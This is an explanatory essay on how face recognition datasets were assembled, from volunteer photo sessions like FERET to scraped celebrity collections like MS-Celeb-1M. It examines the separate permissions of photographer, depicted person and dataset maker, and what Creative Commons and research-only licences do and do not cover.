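# Consent, licences and the choice of source data in face image datasets

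## Face datasets and the three permissions behind each photograph

A face dataset is a collection of labelled face photographs that researchers and companies use to build and test software that recognises people. Early dataset makers mostly photographed volunteers. Since the late 2000s, many have instead used scraping, the automated downloading of images from websites and search engines, usually without the knowledge of the people pictured. In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) surveyed 133 datasets made between 1976 and 2019 and counted about 145 million images of 17.7 million people.

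Whether those people agreed is harder to establish than it looks, because three parties can give permission for different things. The photographer has rights in the photograph, and the depicted person has a different kind of interest in it. Whoever assembles the dataset then sets conditions for the people who download it. Permission from one of these parties is easily mistaken for permission from all of them.

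### What a face dataset contains

*An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) explains that the labels in a dataset can be names, attributes such as age, or any other description. An identity label, which can be a name or just a number, marks which images show the same person. Researchers use "identity" to mean one labelled person, who usually appears in several images.

Attribute labels describe the face. CelebA, a 2015 dataset of celebrity photographs, labels every image with forty yes-or-no attributes, including "chubby", "double chin" and "attractive". Raji and Fried object that nobody could define "attractive" consistently. Researchers can also add labels years after a dataset is released. The home page of *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a 2007 dataset of news photographs, links to gender labels that two other researchers added in 2017. They started from existing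 attribute data, estimated gender from first names with an online service, and checked the images by eye, none of which required asking the people pictured.

### How a face recogniser learns

A face recogniser is a model, nowadays a neural network, that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data on Individual Face Identification* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) examines ArcFace, an openly available recogniser that takes a crop of 112 by 112 pixels and returns 512 numbers. An individual number may not correspond to any feature we can name, such as the width of the nose. The list is useful only when compared with other lists.

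The idea is older than neural networks. In 1964 Woodrow Bledsoe, the first person to attempt face recognition by computer, described each face by the distances between its features and could process about 40 pictures an hour. What has changed is that the network works out its own description from examples, and this is where the dataset comes in. One widely known method, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, takes three images at a time: an anchor A, a second image P of the same person, and an image N of somebody else. In a common form, the training procedure computes

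loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the stranger's face lies further from the anchor than the matching face does, by at least m. Until then, the procedure adjusts the network's parameters to bring A and P together and push N away. After a great many such adjustments the network tends to place any two pictures of one person close together, even a person who was never in the dataset.

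Nobody could pick the three images without identity labels, which is why anonymous, unsorted faces are of little use for this kind of training and why dataset makers want several pictures of each person. The label need not be a name, but searching by name is the easiest way to find many pictures of the same stranger on the web.

To compare two embeddings a and b, developers commonly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

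cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. The value runs from −1 to 1. With embeddings of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the first pair as one person and reject the second. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, but makes the system miss more true matches.

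Such comparisons are used for two tasks. In verification, the system compares one face with one reference picture, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. In identification, it compares an unknown face with a gallery of known people and returns the closest match.

### Training sets and benchmarks

A face recogniser's training set is the collection of images used to set its parameters. A benchmark is a set of images with an agreed procedure for testing finished systems. The two must not overlap, or a system could score well by memorising the answers. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, therefore, nobody who appears in a training portion appears in the corresponding test portion. One collection can still supply both kinds of data, and a dataset published as a benchmark may later be used for training.

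Whether a face is used for testing or training matters to the person depicted. A face in a benchmark helps to decide which system looks best, but it doesn't affect the parameters of a system that developers only test on it. A face in a training set does affect them, and Dulhanty and Wong tried to measure the effect. They took 50 images each of 1,000 people whose photographs had been used to train ArcFace and 1,000 whose photographs had not, and had the system search for them among more than a million pictures of other people. It ranked the right person first in 79.71% of searches for the people it had trained on and 75.73% of searches for the rest. The gap was nearly seven percentage points among women and little more than one among men.

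The effect is modest, and some of it may have another cause. The researchers balanced the two groups by gender, but they formed the groups by checking which names two celebrity datasets had in common, and people in both datasets may differ from people in only one. Still, the result is evidence that inclusion can make a person somewhat easier to find. ArcFace also found about three quarters of the people it had never trained on, which is at least as important for consent, because each person in a training set contributes to a tool that also works on people outside it.

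### Three permissions and one wedding guest

The photographer's permission is a matter of copyright, which governs copying and usually belongs to whoever took the picture or to their employer. The copyright holder uses a licence to state who may copy the work and on what conditions.

Only the person depicted can give consent. Informed consent is given freely, after the person learns what the image will be used for, and with a way to withdraw later. The dataset's maker sets separate terms for anyone who wants a copy, such as allowing only non-commercial research. The maker can use these terms to restrict what downloaders do, but not to grant a permission the maker never had.

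*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data for fairness research, describes copyright as a separate framework that people often conflate with consent. According to the survey, computer vision researchers frequently assume that a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence allowing reuse on stated conditions, covers intellectual property, consent and ethics.

The permissions behind one photograph can come from different people, years apart. Suppose a friend of the couple photographs a guest at a wedding and uploads the picture to Flickr, a photo-sharing site, under a Creative Commons licence. Some years later a university team downloads it along with millions of others, crops out the guest's face, gives it an identity number and publishes the collection for non-commercial research. A doctoral student in another country accepts the team's terms and trains a face recogniser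 on the collection.

The photographer has agreed to let others reuse the photograph under the licence's conditions, quite possibly with blogs and slide shows in mind. The team has agreed to follow those conditions and has added some of its own, which the student has accepted. The guest has agreed, at most, to a friend taking a picture at a party. Nobody asked her about the upload, the licence, the crop or the training, so her consent to them is missing even though everyone else may have kept to the terms they accepted. She also cannot ask anyone to remove her, because she does not know the dataset exists.

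If the guest had taken the picture herself, she would hold the copyright and could license it, but a licence to copy would still not show that she knew about face recognition. If instead she had signed a form agreeing to face recognition research but the photographer had refused a licence, the team would have her consent but no right to copy the picture.

MegaFace, a dataset that a team at the University of Washington released in 2016, consists of faces from Flickr photographs, all under Creative Commons licences. Harvey (2021) reports in *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"* that it contains 672,057 identities from the albums of 48,383 users, or about fourteen identities for each account holder who had chosen a licence. Even if all the account holders had wanted their pictures in a face dataset, most of the people shown would have had no say.

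A researcher who takes the pictures himself may still lack some of the permissions. Spacek's database holds 7,900 images of 395 people, mainly first-year undergraduates. He lets others download the images for their own research but forbids them to publish any. He explains, more plainly than most dataset makers, that he does not have signed releases from everyone, so the right to display the images remains, strictly speaking, with the people in them.

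### From volunteers to downloaded photographs

The history begins with Bledsoe's work in 1964, which was funded by an undisclosed intelligence agency and used a book of police mugshots, whose subjects had not volunteered to be photographed. Government datasets continued to use mugshots, while laboratories made small collections of their own. The Olivetti Research Laboratory's *The ORL face database* has ten pictures each of 40 people, taken in Cambridge, England, between 1992 and 1994 against a plain dark background. Raji and Fried found that papers on datasets from photo shoots often explicitly mention the subjects' consent and who owned the photographs.

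FERET (Face Recognition Technology) is the best documented of the early collections. The US Department of Defense's counterdrug technology office sponsored it. *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, a history by NIST, the US standards institute that now distributes the data, gives the aim as developing tools for security, intelligence and law enforcement staff. Researchers had typically reported success rates above 95% on private collections of fewer than 50 people, and nobody could compare their results until FERET provided a common set of images. Its makers gathered 14,126 images of 1,199 people in 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996. Some of those people came back more than two years after their first sitting. The whole program, including research and testing, cost over $6.5 million.

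*FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) describes sessions run by a photographer and two assistants. One assistant briefed each volunteer and obtained a signed release, which the report says US privacy law made necessary; the other directed the volunteer to turn towards marks on the wall. An identity number replaced the volunteer's name. One digit in each file name recorded whether the picture could appear in a publication, so this permission stayed with the image. At first the program gave the data only to researchers in the United States, because of legal questions about people's rights to their own facial images.

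The sitters are harder to trace. Palumbo (2026), in *These were the 'Adams and Eves' of facial recognition technology*, reports on the artist Trevor Paglen, who exhibits portraits from the Defense Department's 1990s data. The article describes the sitters as "thousands of government employees", but NIST counted 1,199. It is also unclear whether most of them worked for the government. *The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues, 1998) places the sessions at George Mason University as well as at Army Research Laboratory sites, which suggests that the sitters included students and university staff.

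In 2009 the US government paid for a test at the University of Maryland that compared trained human examiners with commercial software, using FERET pictures. The privacy assessment for the test, the Department of Homeland Security's *Security and Video Quality for the Public Safety Statement of Requirements Project* (2009), states that every FERET volunteer had signed a form that notified them their images would be used for face recognition research and recorded their consent. It adds that NIST cannot contact the volunteers to ask again, because the database holds no names or contact details. Volunteers also cannot look up their own pictures, because finding one would mean going through everyone else's.

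FERET therefore meets most of the definition of informed consent but falls short on withdrawal, because the anonymity that protected the volunteers also prevented them from withdrawing. The scope of their consent is also a problem. Testing human examiners against software is clearly face recognition research, but it is less clear that the volunteers agreed to help start an industry. NIST credits many of the algorithms in the FERET tests as the basis of later commercial systems. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* points out that people who consent to being in a dataset do not necessarily consent to every use of it.

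Under NIST's *Color FERET Database Release Agreement*, researchers may not pass the images on, even to another unit of the same organisation. They may print them only in technical publications on face recognition, with at most 15 images in each. Applicants send a standard email and receive an account through a largely automated process, according to NIST's *color FERET Database* page, although access is supposedly decided case by case.

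Labeled Faces in the Wild reversed nearly all of these choices. Its images come from captioned Yahoo News photographs that researchers at Berkeley had collected a few years earlier. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2008), in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, ran a face detector over them, removed false detections and duplicates, named each face from its caption or from general knowledge, and cropped the results to a uniform size. None of these steps involved contacting anyone in the pictures. The resulting dataset has 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Of these people, 4,069 appear only once, so their images can't be used in matching pairs, only in pairs of different people.

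The makers presented the lack of control as the point of the dataset, and they had a reasonable technical argument. Staging variety in a laboratory takes a great deal of labour, and nobody knows the right proportions, such as how many subjects should have sunglasses or beards, or how many backgrounds should contain a basketball court. News photographs are already varied, and the same athlete may appear both in the middle of a match and at a press conference. Huang and colleagues therefore decided from the outset to use only photographs that people had taken for other purposes. This meant they could not brief subjects before they were photographed, as FERET did. They could still have asked for permission afterwards, though contacting thousands of people in the world's news would have been slow.

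The role of names also changed. FERET's makers kept names out of the database, but Huang and colleagues discarded any face they could not name. Their dataset's website lets visitors browse the pictures alphabetically by first name. They have since added a warning to the site that many groups are barely represented and that the dataset was never meant for vetting commercial products, though companies have used it for that.

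Other teams took up the method, and datasets grew. In Raji and Fried's survey, the average dataset had about 2,000 images before 1996, 46,000 between 2007 and 2014, and 2.6 million after that, when neural networks had made very large training sets worth having. Raji and Fried judge that obtaining consent became unmanageable as makers moved to the web. FERET's makers photographed about 80 new people per session. At that pace, it would have taken some 1,250 sessions to cover the nearly 100,000 identities in MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers assembled from the web in 2016.

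## How celebrity photographs are collected, and why nobody is asked

Dataset makers who don't hold photo sessions need another way to know who is in each picture, so they usually start with names. They take a list of well-known people, download pictures that websites or search engines associate with each name, and use software to extract the faces and discard those that seem to belong to someone else. They can do all of this without a reply from anyone on the list.

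### From a list of names to a training set

CASIA-WebFace, a dataset from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a useful example because *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2014) gives counts for most stages of its collection. The team took names from IMDb, the online film database, and included only people born between 1940 and 2014, a range that could include child actors. A person's IMDb page can have a main photo and a gallery. The team skipped people without a main photo and downloaded 903,304 images of 38,423 people. A face detector, a program that locates faces without identifying them, found 1,556,352 faces in 844,126 of these images. The totals include repeats, since a picture of two actors can appear in both their galleries.

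The hard part was attaching a name to each face, because IMDb lists who is in a gallery photo but not which face belongs to whom. The team ran an existing face recogniser over every face, using each person's main photo as a reference, along with any gallery pictures that contained only one face. For group pictures, the program compared each face with the references for the people tagged and matched them by similarity. In one of the paper's examples, a photo from Ben Affleck's gallery shows three faces but has only two name tags, and neither is for the woman. If the program fails to rule out both names for her, her face is labelled with another person's name.

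The team then checked the results by hand and deleted faces in the wrong folder. They dropped everyone with fewer than 15 images. They also dropped 1,043 people whose names matched names in Labeled Faces in the Wild, so that researchers could train on one dataset and test on the other. That left 494,414 images of 10,575 people. Almost three quarters of the people in the original crawl had been removed for reasons related to the images or the benchmark, without regard to their wishes.

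Some errors remained in the dataset. Yi and colleagues could not promise that every label was right, and they thought a few wrong ones might even make a trained system more robust. *Face Recognition via Centralized Coordinate Learning* (2018) mentions a later, corrected version with 455,594 images, 38,820 fewer than the original. If all the removed images were mistakes, about one in thirteen of the original images did not belong there.

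The University of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group used a search engine as well as IMDb to build VGGFace. *VGG Face* (Harvey, 2021), a page on Harvey's website about face datasets, describes how the group ranked IMDb's celebrities by popularity, typed the names into Google Image Search and downloaded 200 pictures for each of 5,000 people. Human annotators decided which of these people had enough good pictures. After the group removed people who were also in two existing benchmarks, 2,622 remained, and the finished dataset has 2.6 million images of them.

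The Oxford group published links to the photographs, together with the position of the face in each, and left researchers to download the images themselves. This happens to favour the people depicted slightly, because someone who gets a photo taken off a website also keeps it from anyone who follows the link later, though not from those who already have a copy. *Face Clustering* (2017) reports that the 2.6 million links yielded only 2.2 million images because the rest were broken. Many of the downloaded files were exact duplicates, typically pictures with the wrong name or the placeholder that a website shows when a photo is gone. Excluding them left 1.7 million images.

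Several people can share a name. Earlier dataset makers often dropped ambiguous names such as Mike Smith, which accidentally exempted some people. *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) removed this exemption by taking its list from Freebase, a public database of facts in which every entry has its own key, so the actress Anne Hathaway is distinct from Shakespeare's wife. The Microsoft team selected the entries for real people, left out anyone whose appearance was unknown, ranked the rest by how often they appeared on the web, and kept the top million. They then distributed about 10 million images of the first 100,000, with the faces already cropped.

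They worked much more slowly on the benchmark that went with these images, spending hundreds of hours on it. They chose 1,500 people from the list and searched for each by name, by name and profession, and, where they had it, by the name in other languages. They judged about 30,000 of the resulting pictures themselves. At least two of them looked at each picture, and when in doubt they read the web page it came from.

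The largest of these datasets are too big to check by hand. In *WebFace260M*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021) began with 260 million faces under four million names, which they had downloaded from the internet, according to an extended version of the paper (2022). They cleaned the collection by self-training, in which a model sorts the data, a new model learns from the sorted data, and the new model sorts it again. This removed half of the identities and more than four fifths of the faces. The cleaned part, WebFace42M, was then the largest public face recognition training set its makers knew of.

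| Dataset | Year | Source of the names | People | Images | Images per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 2014 | IMDb | 10,575 | 494,414 | 47 |
| VGGFace | 2015 | IMDb, by popularity | 2,622 | 2.6 million | 990 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 2016 | Freebase, by web mentions | nearly 100,000 | about 10 million | 100 |
| WebFace42M | 2021 | a list of four million names | 2 million | 42 million | 21 |

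### Why the makers chose celebrities

A face recogniser learns most from pictures of one person that differ in age, lighting and expression, and a working actor has decades of them. The pictures have also already been labelled, by a film database, a caption writer or a fan, so the dataset's maker only has to check the name. With private people, the maker would first have to find out who they were. Yi and colleagues considered downloading random faces from the internet and identifying them afterwards, and called it a nearly impossible mission.

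Guo and colleagues add that pictures of celebrities can be shared. They point out that security agencies may hold many labelled faces but cannot publish them, whereas a celebrity dataset can go to everybody "under certain licenses". They also write that recognising celebrities "represents public interest". They seem to mean that people who use image search want to know about celebrities, which is more a commercial point than an ethical one.

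Researchers built the datasets because they had no access to the large collections inside companies. In 2014 Facebook had trained a recogniser on 4.4 million images of 4,030 people, and a year later Google used 100 to 200 million images of eight million people. Yi and colleagues argued that most researchers lacked the data to contribute to large-scale face recognition, and that nobody could tell whether a published method was better than another or had just been trained on more pictures. The Oxford group made a similar case for VGGFace, and in 2021 Zhu and colleagues still hoped to "close the data gap between academia and industry".

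The point about comparison is sound, and it was also the reason for FERET in the 1990s. However, it supports having a common dataset and has little bearing on whether the people in it should agree first. Yi and colleagues remark that Facebook might never release its collection because of its users' privacy, but they do not discuss in the same way the privacy of the people whose pictures they used instead. Harvey adds that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, partly funded VGGFace, so the project was not only an effort by universities to catch up with companies.

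### How far "public figure" stretched

The makers' choice of subjects suggests a partial defence, which is that the people are public figures. Someone who seeks a public career accepts that strangers will photograph them and write about them, unlike the wedding guest whose photo ended up on Flickr. A film star's face is also already well known, so a system that recognises it reveals little. But a star who poses on a red carpet has agreed only to press coverage, not to helping train a recogniser.

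The defence also depends on who counts as a celebrity. Guo and colleagues report that more than 90% of the million people on their list appeared in fewer than 30 web documents, while the most famous appeared in over a million. Fewer than 100,000 people therefore appeared in 30 or more, so the least known of those whose images Microsoft distributed probably appeared in 30 or fewer.

The design of the benchmark pushed researchers towards the obscure end of the list. If the team had chosen test subjects in proportion to their fame, almost nobody from the lower 90% would have come up. They therefore made the chance of choosing a person proportional to

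f^(1/√5)

where f is the number of web documents that mention the person. The exponent is about 0.45, which flattens the differences. A star with a million mentions is 100,000 times as famous as someone with ten, but only about 172 times as likely to be chosen. As a result, about a quarter of the test subjects came from the lower 90%. The team kept most of the test names secret, so that competitors would have to cover as many of the million as they could. Guo and colleagues state this as their intention. In effect the benchmark rewarded researchers for collecting pictures of people whom hardly anybody had written about.

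MS-Celeb-1M also gave the people depicted a different role, because its task was to recognise each of them by name, using "all the possibly collected face images of this individual on the web". CASIA-WebFace was meant to teach a system about faces in general, so any 10,000 people with enough pictures would have done.

In *Microsoft Celeb*, Harvey (2021) looked up who the people in the dataset were. Most were American and British actors, but a keyword search of their Wikipedia descriptions also found 798 journalists, who appeared in 69,219 images. The dataset contained 220 pictures of the artist and activist Ai Weiwei, 107 of the security expert Bruce Schneier and 104 of Laura Poitras, who makes films about surveillance. Journalists made up less than 1% of the people with images, and Harvey chose the other names to make a point. Still, these examples show that the selection took no account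 of people's occupations or their views of the technology. Being recognised does little harm to an actor but may do a good deal to a reporter who meets confidential sources.

The remaining 900,000 people were on the list without any pictures. They included Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote a book on surveillance capitalism; Julie Brill, a former member of the US commission that protects consumer privacy; and Trevor Paglen, the artist who exhibits the FERET portraits. Microsoft had distributed only their names, but others could use the names to search for pictures. According to Harvey, researchers from a joint laboratory of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the company SenseTime did so, and added about seven million images of another 285,000 people. Microsoft removed its own images in 2019, but this did not help people whose pictures others had collected from the list of names.

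### What was already public, and what was not

A related defence is that the images were already on the web, so the makers revealed nothing. This is true of each individual photograph, since anyone can open an actor's gallery on IMDb.

The dataset built from these photographs was new, though. IMDb showed a group and a few names, and Yi and colleagues worked out which face went with which name. They then collected each person's faces from many pages, cropped them and put them in a folder. A fan could do this for one actor over a weekend, but the dataset covers 10,575 people in a form that a computer can learn from. It was valuable because IMDb did not already provide this.

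Public access also doesn't give a downloader the right to share pictures with others. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from public videos of Brazilian politicians, but they note that they have no right to display the full dataset publicly, and they release it only to academics who apply.

The defence works best for people who control what is online about them, since they can take down a portrait they published. Most of the people in these datasets did not upload the pictures, and once a team hands out copies, deleting the original does not remove them.

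### Too many to ask

Dataset makers can also argue that asking for consent is impossible, and for WebFace260M this is clearly true. At one minute per person, writing to four million people would take one person working full time more than thirty years, not counting the time needed to find addresses. Some people on such lists cannot answer because they are dead, since Guo and colleagues included anyone born since 1846.

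The argument that asking everyone would take too much work is less convincing for the smaller datasets. VGGFace has 2,622 people, only about twice as many as the 1,199 who signed releases for FERET, and its makers had enough labour to show annotators up to a million search results. The Microsoft team read web pages about the 1,500 people in their benchmark. Diano and colleagues had annotators inspect every frame extracted from 10,811 videos of 5,103 politicians, whose offices generally have postal addresses. Writing to each person would have been a modest amount of work compared with these efforts.

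The main obstacle to asking celebrities for consent may be how they would answer. Many would refuse, ignore the letter or ask for money, and those who agreed might differ from the rest in age, nationality or profession. That would weaken a benchmark meant to measure whether a system works equally well for everybody, but the cause would be people saying no, not an inability to ask them. The makers of the largest datasets also chose their own scale. If a project is too big for consent, they could make it smaller, though they would have to estimate and defend the loss of accuracy.

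Publishing a notice or a searchable list of names would be easier than collecting signed consent forms. Neither would amount to informed consent, since a person who never sees the notice or list has agreed to nothing, but either would at least let people find out that their photographs are in a dataset.

### Research as a reason

Dulhanty and Wong observe that some computer vision researchers justify collecting images without consent on the grounds that their work is non-commercial. Research deserves some latitude, because its results are open to everyone and can expose the faults of commercial systems. But in medicine and psychology, scientists must normally seek consent, or ask an ethics committee for an exemption, precisely because they are doing research on people.

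The benchmark's purpose was never purely academic. Guo and colleagues name image search, automatic captions and the analysis of news video as applications. Microsoft ran competitions on it, and Harvey reports that a Beijing company, OrionStar, won in 2017 and advertised the result. None of this was hidden or necessarily wrong, but a person who would have agreed to a university study might have refused this project, and the makers could have found out only by asking.

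### Whether anyone is harmed

The remaining defence is that being one face among millions hurts nobody. In a 2020 experiment relevant to this claim, Dulhanty and Wong found that ArcFace identified people from its training data about four percentage points more often than other people. The strength of this evidence depends on how they measured the gap.

They tested a version of ArcFace trained on a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M with 5,179,510 images of 93,431 people. The test pictures came from VGGFace2, another celebrity dataset. It had 5,902 people who were also on the training list and 3,229 who were not, and the researchers drew one group at random from each set. For each search, they hid one picture of a person among the strangers and used another picture of the same person to look for it. Trying every pairing gives 2,450 searches per person and 2.45 million per group.

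The gap persists when the system returns a longer list, which matters because an investigator is likely to look at more than one candidate. The right picture was among the first ten results in 90.82% of searches for people in the training data and 86.58% for the others, and among the first hundred in 92.72% and 89.22%. Being in the training data reduced by about a sixth the share of searches in which the system failed to rank the right picture first, a disadvantage for anyone who would rather not be found.

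Dulhanty and Wong suggest that the model had partly memorised the people it trained on. The real effect could be larger than they measured, because they matched people by name and would have wrongly counted anyone whose name was spelled differently in the two lists as absent from the training data. It could also be smaller, because they had no labels for skin type and could only assume that it was distributed the same way in both groups. They tested one model and did not estimate how much the gap would change with another thousand people.

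The experiment is now out of date. ArcFace was the best open academic system in NIST's verification test at the time, but developers have since trained on far larger collections. Diano and colleagues tested a recogniser trained on WebFace260M, and it picked the right politician out of 70,861 official portraits for 95.41% of the video frames. The task differs too much from the 2020 one for a direct comparison, and some of the politicians may have been among WebFace260M's four million names. Still, when a system is right this often, being in the training data can do little to make a person easier to find, except in poor pictures. The recogniser was right for only 19.10% of the most degraded frames.

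Image generators create a more recent risk. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) took the names and photos of 1,269 people from Wikipedia and had four generators, all published by 2024, depict each person four times from the name alone. They used ArcFace to compare the generated images with the real photo. The more people had visited someone's Wikipedia page, the closer the likeness tended to be, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the generator.

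Alper and colleagues also tried invented names that resembled the real ones, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. A generator that has learned a person's face draws it much the same way each time, but for an unknown name it produces a different face on each attempt. From such patterns alone, they could tell real names from invented ones in 79% of cases for the generator that reproduced people best, and in 90% of cases among the more famous half of the names. For the least-known tenth, they did hardly better than chance.

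The result is evidence against the idea that fame makes scraping harmless, because a stranger can generate a convincing fake picture of a famous person by typing their name, but cannot do this for most private people. It does not prove that CASIA-WebFace or its successors caused harm, because these generators were trained on web images in general and their training data is not fully public.

Harvey raises the graver possibility that MS-Celeb-1M contributed to a system for tracking foreign journalists in China. In 2021 the research firm IPVM found documents about the system, which Huawei was helping to build, and Huawei researchers had used the dataset. This does not show that the celebrity pictures contributed to the system. Such a link would be hard to prove or rule out, because a trained model carries no record of whose faces it was trained on. Any harm would fall on the people being tracked,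 most of whom were never in the dataset.

People who are not harmed by the collection of their photographs may still have wanted a say in it. FERET's volunteers signed releases even though sitting for a photograph was unlikely to harm them.

### What papers from 2025 and 2026 offer the people they depict

Recent papers discuss the missing consent more openly, and some offer the people depicted other protections. Diano and colleagues had their project approved by the ethics committee for human and social sciences at the Federal University of Paraná, so someone other than the researchers weighed the politicians' interests, though the committee could not consent on their behalf. The team also blurred everyone else in the videos, which protects people who never stood for office. The politicians whose faces appear in the paper gave written consent to the publication. Since the team could ask these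 politicians, it cannot have left others unasked because politicians are unreachable.

Alper and colleagues acknowledge that the people in NAMESAKES did not explicitly consent. They justify including them on other grounds: everyone in the dataset meets Wikipedia's standard of notability, the photographs carry licences that allow reuse, and the purpose is to help people find out whether a generator has learned their face. They promise to remove anyone who asks, and they publish the origin of each image so that people can trace it. Their notion of a public figure is again broad. On the day they measured, the Wikipedia pages of the best-known people in the dataset had close to 100,000 visits, and those of the least-known had about ten.

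An opt-out lets people have their photographs removed, but only if they have heard of the dataset, and the least-known people are the least likely to hear of it. It also keeps anyone who does nothing in the dataset, whereas informed consent would leave them out. The dataset covers 1,269 people with public biographies, so the team could have messaged each of them and offered removal before publishing.

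Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, also have a protective aim. Their benchmark, UTILFACE, tests software that alters images of faces to prevent recognition systems from identifying them. They pooled four large datasets, including WebFace42M and a descendant of MS-Celeb-1M, and selected 99,928 images of 2,069 people. They state that the original makers collected all these images without individual consent. They released file names and scripts instead of the pictures, so researchers must already have the four datasets to assemble the same selection.

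This usefully keeps another copy of someone's face from circulating. Wei and colleagues also promise removal on request, but they can only remove an entry from their list, and the picture stays in the dataset it came from. The list identifies people by codes that only holders of the source data can interpret, which protects the people depicted from outsiders but also makes it hard for them to find their own entries and request removal.

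Wei, Cen and colleagues (2025) also withhold the celebrity photographs used in *MICo-150K*, a dataset for teaching generators to combine several pictures into one, such as two people in a given street. Their sources included 144,000 photos of 5,403 celebrities. To reduce the risk to privacy and to people's rights over their own image, they release only metadata and an index of the celebrity photos they selected. They say the dataset contains no private, scraped or user-uploaded photographs.

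That assurance covers less than it seems to. The team did not crawl the web for the celebrity pictures, because all of them came from an earlier public dataset. But somebody collected them first, and a licence from that dataset's makers is not the celebrities' consent. The protection is also incomplete because the team accepted a composite picture only if ArcFace still matched the faces in it to the originals. The team may therefore distribute a recognisable likeness of a celebrity, in a scene that never took place, while withholding the original photograph.

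*Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (Pararajasingham, 2026), a small study of masks and sunglasses in face recognition, reports downloading three existing datasets from public repositories. It states plainly that the records supplied with them "do not establish individual participant consent or complete image-use permissions". No ethics committee reviewed the project, and the paper claims neither an approval nor an exemption. The release leaves out the face images, which avoids creating another copy, but the paper offers the people depicted no way to be removed. Pararajasingham could hardly have done much more by then, because a researcher who downloads a dataset years after its collection usually cannot contact the people in it and can only report that their consent cannot be shown.

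## What Creative Commons and research-only licences cover

Someone who downloads a dataset years after its collection usually gets a licence with it, but seldom evidence of consent. Pictures from Flickr generally carry a Creative Commons licence that the uploader chose, while celebrity collections more often have research-only terms that the dataset's maker wrote. The person depicted sets neither, unless she uploaded the picture herself.

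### The four conditions

Creative Commons is a non-profit organisation that has offered free standard licences since 2002. Its FAQ describes six, all of which require users to credit the creator (Attribution, or BY). Five add one or more conditions: NonCommercial (NC) forbids commercial use, NoDerivatives (ND) forbids sharing adapted versions, and ShareAlike (SA) requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same licence.

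The conditions apply only when a use needs the copyright holder's permission, so a user can disregard them if an exception such as fair use in the United States allows the copying. Creative Commons says in a primer on AI training that three of the four conditions apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. A company that trains a face recogniser on Flickr photographs and keeps everything in-house therefore does not have to credit the photographers. If the training needs permission, the company must still leave out photographs under NC licences.

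Many photographers set limits on how their work can be used. *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem* (Harvey, 2022) reproduces Flickr's counts from February 2022, when 464 million photos and videos on the site had one of the six Creative Commons licences. These made up at most 2.3% of everything on Flickr, and nearly two thirds of them had licences that prohibited commercial use.

| Condition | What it requires | When it applies, if copyright permission is needed | Share of Flickr items under the six licences |
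|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution (BY) | Credit the creator | Public sharing | 100% |
| NonCommercial (NC) | No commercial use | Any use | 65% |
| ShareAlike (SA) | Same licence for adaptations | Public sharing of adaptations | 38% |
| NoDerivatives (ND) | No sharing of adaptations | Public sharing of adaptations | 29% |

The primer also describes how a developer would follow the conditions in every case, which Creative Commons warns probably goes further than copyright law requires. The developer would leave ND pictures out of the training data. If the data included NC pictures, every stage from copying the data to sharing the finished model would have to be non-commercial.

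None of the conditions concerns the face in the picture. Many countries give people some control over the use of their likeness, through rights such as privacy, publicity or personality rights. A photographer who applies a Creative Commons licence agrees not to use any such rights of his own to block the reuse he has allowed. The licence does not affect other people's rights, and Creative Commons tells reusers that they may need permission from those people. The one-page summary of its most permissive licence, *Attribution 4.0 International*, includes the same warning.

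In a self-portrait, the photographer is also the person depicted, so the licence does waive some of that person's own rights, although even an explicit waiver would not amount to informed consent. According to Creative Commons' comparison of its licence versions, only version 4.0, from 2013, makes the waiver explicit. The sample records that Harvey prints from Flickr-based datasets have version 2.0 licences.

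The New Zealand government's *Guidance note 6*, on data.govt.nz, tells public agencies what to do if licensing a photo might infringe the rights of someone recognisable in it. The agency should either withhold the photo or get a signed release from that person that is as broad as the licence. If the licence allows anyone to reuse the photo for any purpose, this is a lot to ask of someone photographed as a wedding guest. But only the photographer could easily ask, and Flickr users had no comparable instruction when they chose a licence from a menu.

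### Creative Commons on face recognition and AI training

In March 2019, NBC News reported that IBM had gathered links to a million Flickr photos for research on face recognition, a project that later led to a class action. Creative Commons replied in *Use and Fair Use* that its licences solve one problem, restrictive copyright, and that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". It said that privacy, research ethics and surveillance were matters for public policy.

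*AI Commons*, a project of the European think tank Open Future, criticised this statement as shifting responsibility to others. The statement described the law correctly. A licence that tried to protect the depicted person would put the photographer in charge of her privacy, and he may not share her wishes. The criticism is stronger when applied to what the licences make possible. HOLO's *Creative Commons Licenses Feed Biometric Datasets, Adam Harvey Warns* (2023) quotes Harvey's argument that ordinary copyright does not prevent biometric use either, but does forbid others to redistribute the image file, which a Creative Commons licence allows. Links to images break, as many of VGGFace's did, so dataset makers need to redistribute the files if they want everyone to train and test on the same pictures.

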